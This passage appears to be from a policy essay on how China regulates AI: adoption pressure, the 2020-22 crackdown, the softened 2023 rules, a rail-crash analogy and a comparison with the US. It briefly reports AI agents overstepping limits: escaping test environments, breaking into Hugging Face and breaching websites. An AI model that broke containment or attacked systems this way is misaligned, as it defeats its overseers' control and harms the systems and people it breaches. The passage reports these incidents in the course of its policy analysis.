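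Officials are also responsible for growth and AI adoption. After DeepSeek's success, local governments and state companies rushed to install its models despite billions of dollars of debt. Singer and Sheehan attribute this partly to provincial leaders who wanted to attract investment and look competent. An official who delays a hospital's AI system misses a target that year, and no statistics record any accident the delay prevented.

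Wide use could also bring problems to light. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer suggests that Western governments treat the adoption drive as a live experiment and learn from it. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, according to the security minister's article in China Daily. But a government can learn from the experiment only if people report what goes wrong, and officials with adoption targets have little reason to look for problems.

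Beijing may also believe that slowing AI development would keep China behind the United States. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told the Guardian that the government regards AI as a core capability for national sovereignty and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in America's lead (reported by the Greek news site Enikos). Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, adds that Chinese companies believe runaway self-improvement is a long way off, partly because they are short of computing power. They therefore see little reason to slow down when they have strong reasons to catch up.

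Chinese opinion is less uniform than this suggests. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" and the state-run Global Times a "Cold War script". But Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls on China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang 2026, with Matt Sheehan) finds that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how he and others talk about China. Similar calls from American executives and over 1,000 AI company employees that summer had drawn no official statement. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed interest in a slower pace. Zhuang and Sheehan call the general mood sceptical, but scepticism leaves more room for negotiation than a flat refusal would.

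The last objection is secrecy. Chinese companies report serious incidents to the authorities, who don't have to tell the public or other developers. If one company's agent escapes a common test environment, a rival using the same environment may learn about it only when its own agent escapes too.

Some confidentiality is sensible, because a company is more likely to report a failure if the report won't be made public. But regulators can encourage reporting without keeping everything secret. Zhang and colleagues note that under the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Chinese regulators could adopt that principle and publish the technical lesson without naming the company.

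### The platform crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The state showed its power to stop companies most clearly from 2020, when regulators began acting against Ant Group, Alibaba and Didi. Around the same time, the government also wrecked a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. Ordering a company to suspend one training run would be a small intervention by comparison.

However, the leadership used this power for other purposes. Singer and Sheehan connect the crackdown to Xi's campaign against inequality in technology wealth, economic self-reliance, and political control around the Party's hundredth anniversary in 2021. The crackdown shows what the state can do when its leaders feel strongly about something, but it is much weaker evidence that they would feel strongly about a dangerous capability that had not yet harmed anyone.

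The CAC also issued two sets of AI rules in this period. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and those on deepfakes in January 2023. Singer and Sheehan find that the rules had some practical effect, such as getting platforms to let users switch off recommendations. Other provisions were too vague to enforce, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

The most useful result for safety was the administrative system that the CAC built to enforce these rules. The agency set up a compulsory register of algorithms, which it later adapted for generative AI, and its officials gained experience questioning AI companies about their products. The campaign was mostly about politics and market power, but it created part of the release check that safety advocates now want to extend.

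State mobilisation may also have made companies more cautious about what they say. Singer and Sheehan expect AI developers to hesitate to depart from the Party's unspoken norms as it pays them more attention, even on frontier safety, where many had been fairly free to set their own policies. A laboratory that discovered an alarming ability would have to guess whether officials wanted to hear about it. The worry is reasonable, but there is no public case of a Chinese laboratory keeping quiet for that reason.

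### The softened draft and the delayed law

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules that would have required generative AI developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and output, a standard Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Any large collection of internet text contains mistakes and contradictions, so a developer could hardly have complied without throwing most of it away.

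Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. Companies lobbied more quietly, especially Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft rules. The final rules, released in July, reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

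Regulators had retreated by July 2023, after China's economy grew by only 3.1 per cent in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. This is weaker evidence that growth takes priority over safety than it first appears, because the standard they gave up would have done little for safety. A rule that every developer breaks lets officials punish whichever one they like, and it doesn't help them identify the most dangerous model. Later technical standards were still burdensome, but they gave companies a clearer way to comply.

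In 2023, scholars and companies got a national rule changed within three months, so the system is more open to outside expertise than its reputation suggests. Scholars who want tests for dangerous capabilities could use the same route. They would probably have a harder time, because the scholars and companies had wanted the same thing in 2023, and a demanding new test would set them against each other.

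The fate of China's comprehensive national AI law supports the pessimists more clearly. Discussion of the law had grown during the crackdown, when officials felt confident. After ChatGPT appeared, Singer and Sheehan report, China delayed its plans and made smaller changes to existing rules. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang called for "a relaxed environment for the development of the AI industry", as The Strategist noted. The NDRC was still promising faster AI legislation in November 2026.

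A general law could have given one agency clear authority over models that companies train but don't release, which the filing rules largely miss. But a law from 2023 might well have concentrated on censorship, and smaller rules are quicker to update. Still, regulators need legal authority to enter and inspect a laboratory, and years of adjustments to rules for public services haven't clearly provided it.

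### The Wenzhou rail collision

China's high-speed railway is a much more detailed case of a state programme that grew faster than its safety checks. It is only an analogy, because trains and AI models fail in very different ways. It is useful mainly because the government investigated the failure and published the results.

On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning struck near the eastern city of Wenzhou and a high-speed train lost power. The signalling system also failed, and another train ran into the back of the first. Forty people died and 172 were injured. Within days, officials faced angry accusations that they had hidden facts and stifled news coverage to protect the rail expansion (Wong, 2011, *China’s Wen moves to win back public confidence after train crash*, Reuters).

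The official report came out on 28 December. The legal deadline had been 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011), and even state media criticised the delay. The findings were still severe. Xinhua reported in Beijing Review's *Design Flaws, Mismanagement Blamed for Train Crash* (2011) that investigators blamed major flaws in the signalling equipment, chaotic management at the institute that designed it, lax safety controls and a poor emergency response. They also found irregularities in the bidding for the equipment and lapses by the inspectors who should have checked its quality, according to a New York Times summary in Reason Foundation's *China High-Speed Rail Report Cites Flaws in Program Development*.

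The Ministry of Railways had both regulated and operated the railways since it was established. So the organisation that wanted new lines open was also responsible for rejecting unsafe equipment. Critics see the same conflict of interest in AI. The cabinet also criticised the ministry for releasing information too slowly.

Zhang Tao (2019), a researcher at Henan University, studied how information about the crash spread. He found that fragmentary reports and uncertainty can feed public anxiety and rumours, which hamper the rescue and the investigation. He recommends an open, anonymous accident-reporting system led by the government, with officials publishing what they know throughout. A similar system for AI would let an engineer report a near miss without going through a manager who needs the product to launch.

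The government's response to the crash supports the view that state mobilisation helps safety oversight. According to the timeline in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011), the State Council set up an investigation team the day after the crash and decided in August to lower train speeds. The ministry halted construction and recalled all the flawed equipment. Investment in railways fell by about a third, from over 700 billion yuan in 2010 to 469 billion in 2011. *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) records that the government admitted it had expanded the network too quickly.

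Safety concerns explain only part of that slowdown. The ministry owed 2.1 trillion yuan by the end of June, before the crash, and Yang and Cao say a financing crisis also held back construction. The punishments were also weaker than they looked. The State Council held 54 officials responsible, but of the three it blamed most, two had lost their posts before the crash and the third died during the investigation.

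Sun (2012), in *“7·23”旅客列车事故的重要启示*, called for stricter management of new railway products during development, stricter approval before they were used, and better emergency response. In 2013 the government abolished the Ministry of Railways and divided its commercial and regulatory work between separate bodies.

China's AI overseers have one advantage that its railway overseers lacked. Companies compete to build the models, and the main regulator of public AI services, the CAC, doesn't build any. But AI is harder to oversee than a railway in other ways. A laboratory might be able to hide an agent's escape, whereas nobody could hide a collision that killed 40 people. Railway engineers could also slow every train and replace every faulty part, but an order to restrict or fix an open-weight model can't reach every copy.

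### Does control follow confidence?

Singer and Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, argue that Chinese leaders impose more control when they feel technologically and economically strong, and loosen it when they feel weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
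| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown and new content rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules, delayed AI law |
| From early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled when they wrote |

They consider the latest period new because confidence in technology and the state of the economy diverged for the first time since 2017. That is doubtful, because by their own account the economy was growing well in the first period while officials thought Chinese AI was behind, and regulation stayed light. The crackdown also began in 2020, a poor year for growth.

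Leaders' confidence in China's technology therefore fits the record better than economic strength does. In the first three periods, leaders regulated strictly only when they thought China had caught up. The pattern is plausible, but three periods are few, and it is easy to find patterns in hindsight.

If technological confidence matters most, control should have tightened after DeepSeek's success, and by 2026 it largely had. Officials reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, introduced rules for human-like chatbots and proposed licences for exporting frontier models. But that same year they also pushed AI adoption harder than ever. The leadership seems to have wanted tight control over where the technology went and how chatbots affected their users, and fast growth in nearly everything else.

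Some of the new attention to risk also came from fear, which the cycle doesn't explain well. Chan describes how the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Chinese officials. A US-based security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. After American models broke out of their test environments, a senior CAC official warned of "extreme loss of control". These officials were reacting to weakness in China's defences and to accidents with American models.

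Sheehan finds in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fears of AI replacing workers have risen sharply over two years among ordinary people and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. The Party is also concerned about the public's fears. If unemployment rises, leaders might restrict AI that replaces workers just when the cycle predicts looser rules.

The cycle is therefore a better guide to how the Party treats companies and content than to how it treats dangerous capabilities. But it suggests that Chinese leaders might relax the rules, as they did after ChatGPT, if an American company suddenly moved far ahead. That would be risky because Chinese laboratories would be rushing at the same time to reproduce an ability that nobody yet knew how to control.

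### The comparison with the United States

Dangerous failures can happen without state mobilisation. American AI laboratories are private and have no equivalent of the new whole national system, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. Chan writes that other American models also escaped and breached websites that year.

The comparison can't show which country's laboratories are safer. American models are more capable, so they can do more damage when something goes wrong, and American incidents are more likely to become public. China's list of known incidents could be shorter because its developers are more careful, its models are weaker or its incidents go unreported. Incidents do happen with Chinese models, as when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test environment.

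Fear of losing is just as strong in Washington. After Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create but also wanted America to stay ahead of China. Both remarks appear in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article in which Chinese experts treat the whole American debate as a plan to contain China.

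Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that when he talks to people about AI safety, he often hears the race argument that America can't slow down because China won't. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story has distorted AI policy in both countries. That distortion would be hard to explain if Chinese state direction were the main cause.

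China's own history supports the same conclusion. The CAC wrote strict rules when officials thought Chinese AI had caught up, then softened them after ChatGPT showed that it hadn't. The economy had also worsened by then, so competition can't be the only cause. Still, officials' changed view of where China ranked explains the softening better than state direction does, because the Party was in charge throughout.

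| Feature | China | United States | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders fear that slowing down means losing | Yes | Yes | Competition |
| A model has got past the limits of a test | Yes, in a British test | Yes, with attacks on real systems | Model capability and weak safeguards; competition may add haste |
| Public AI services need a state check before launch | Yes | No general federal requirement | State control |
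| Ministries run an adoption campaign and write safety rules | Yes | No campaign on this scale | State mobilisation |
| Company leaders publicly call for a slowdown | Rarely, if ever | Yes, several in 2026 | Partly politics, partly different views of the risk |

The last row matters because people inside a laboratory usually know about a danger first. Chan says the founders of Chinese AI companies, unlike Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2015, don't warn that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Some presumably don't believe it, and others may be wary of speaking out because of what happened to Alibaba after its founder criticised regulators.

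American openness hasn't led to a binding federal limit on development either. According to Enikos, in the same week as the argument over Amodei's essay, President Trump dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity. California and New York have done more, passing laws that require large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the government. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It could require a company to explain its precautions, but it didn't give the state a check on the agents before they ran.
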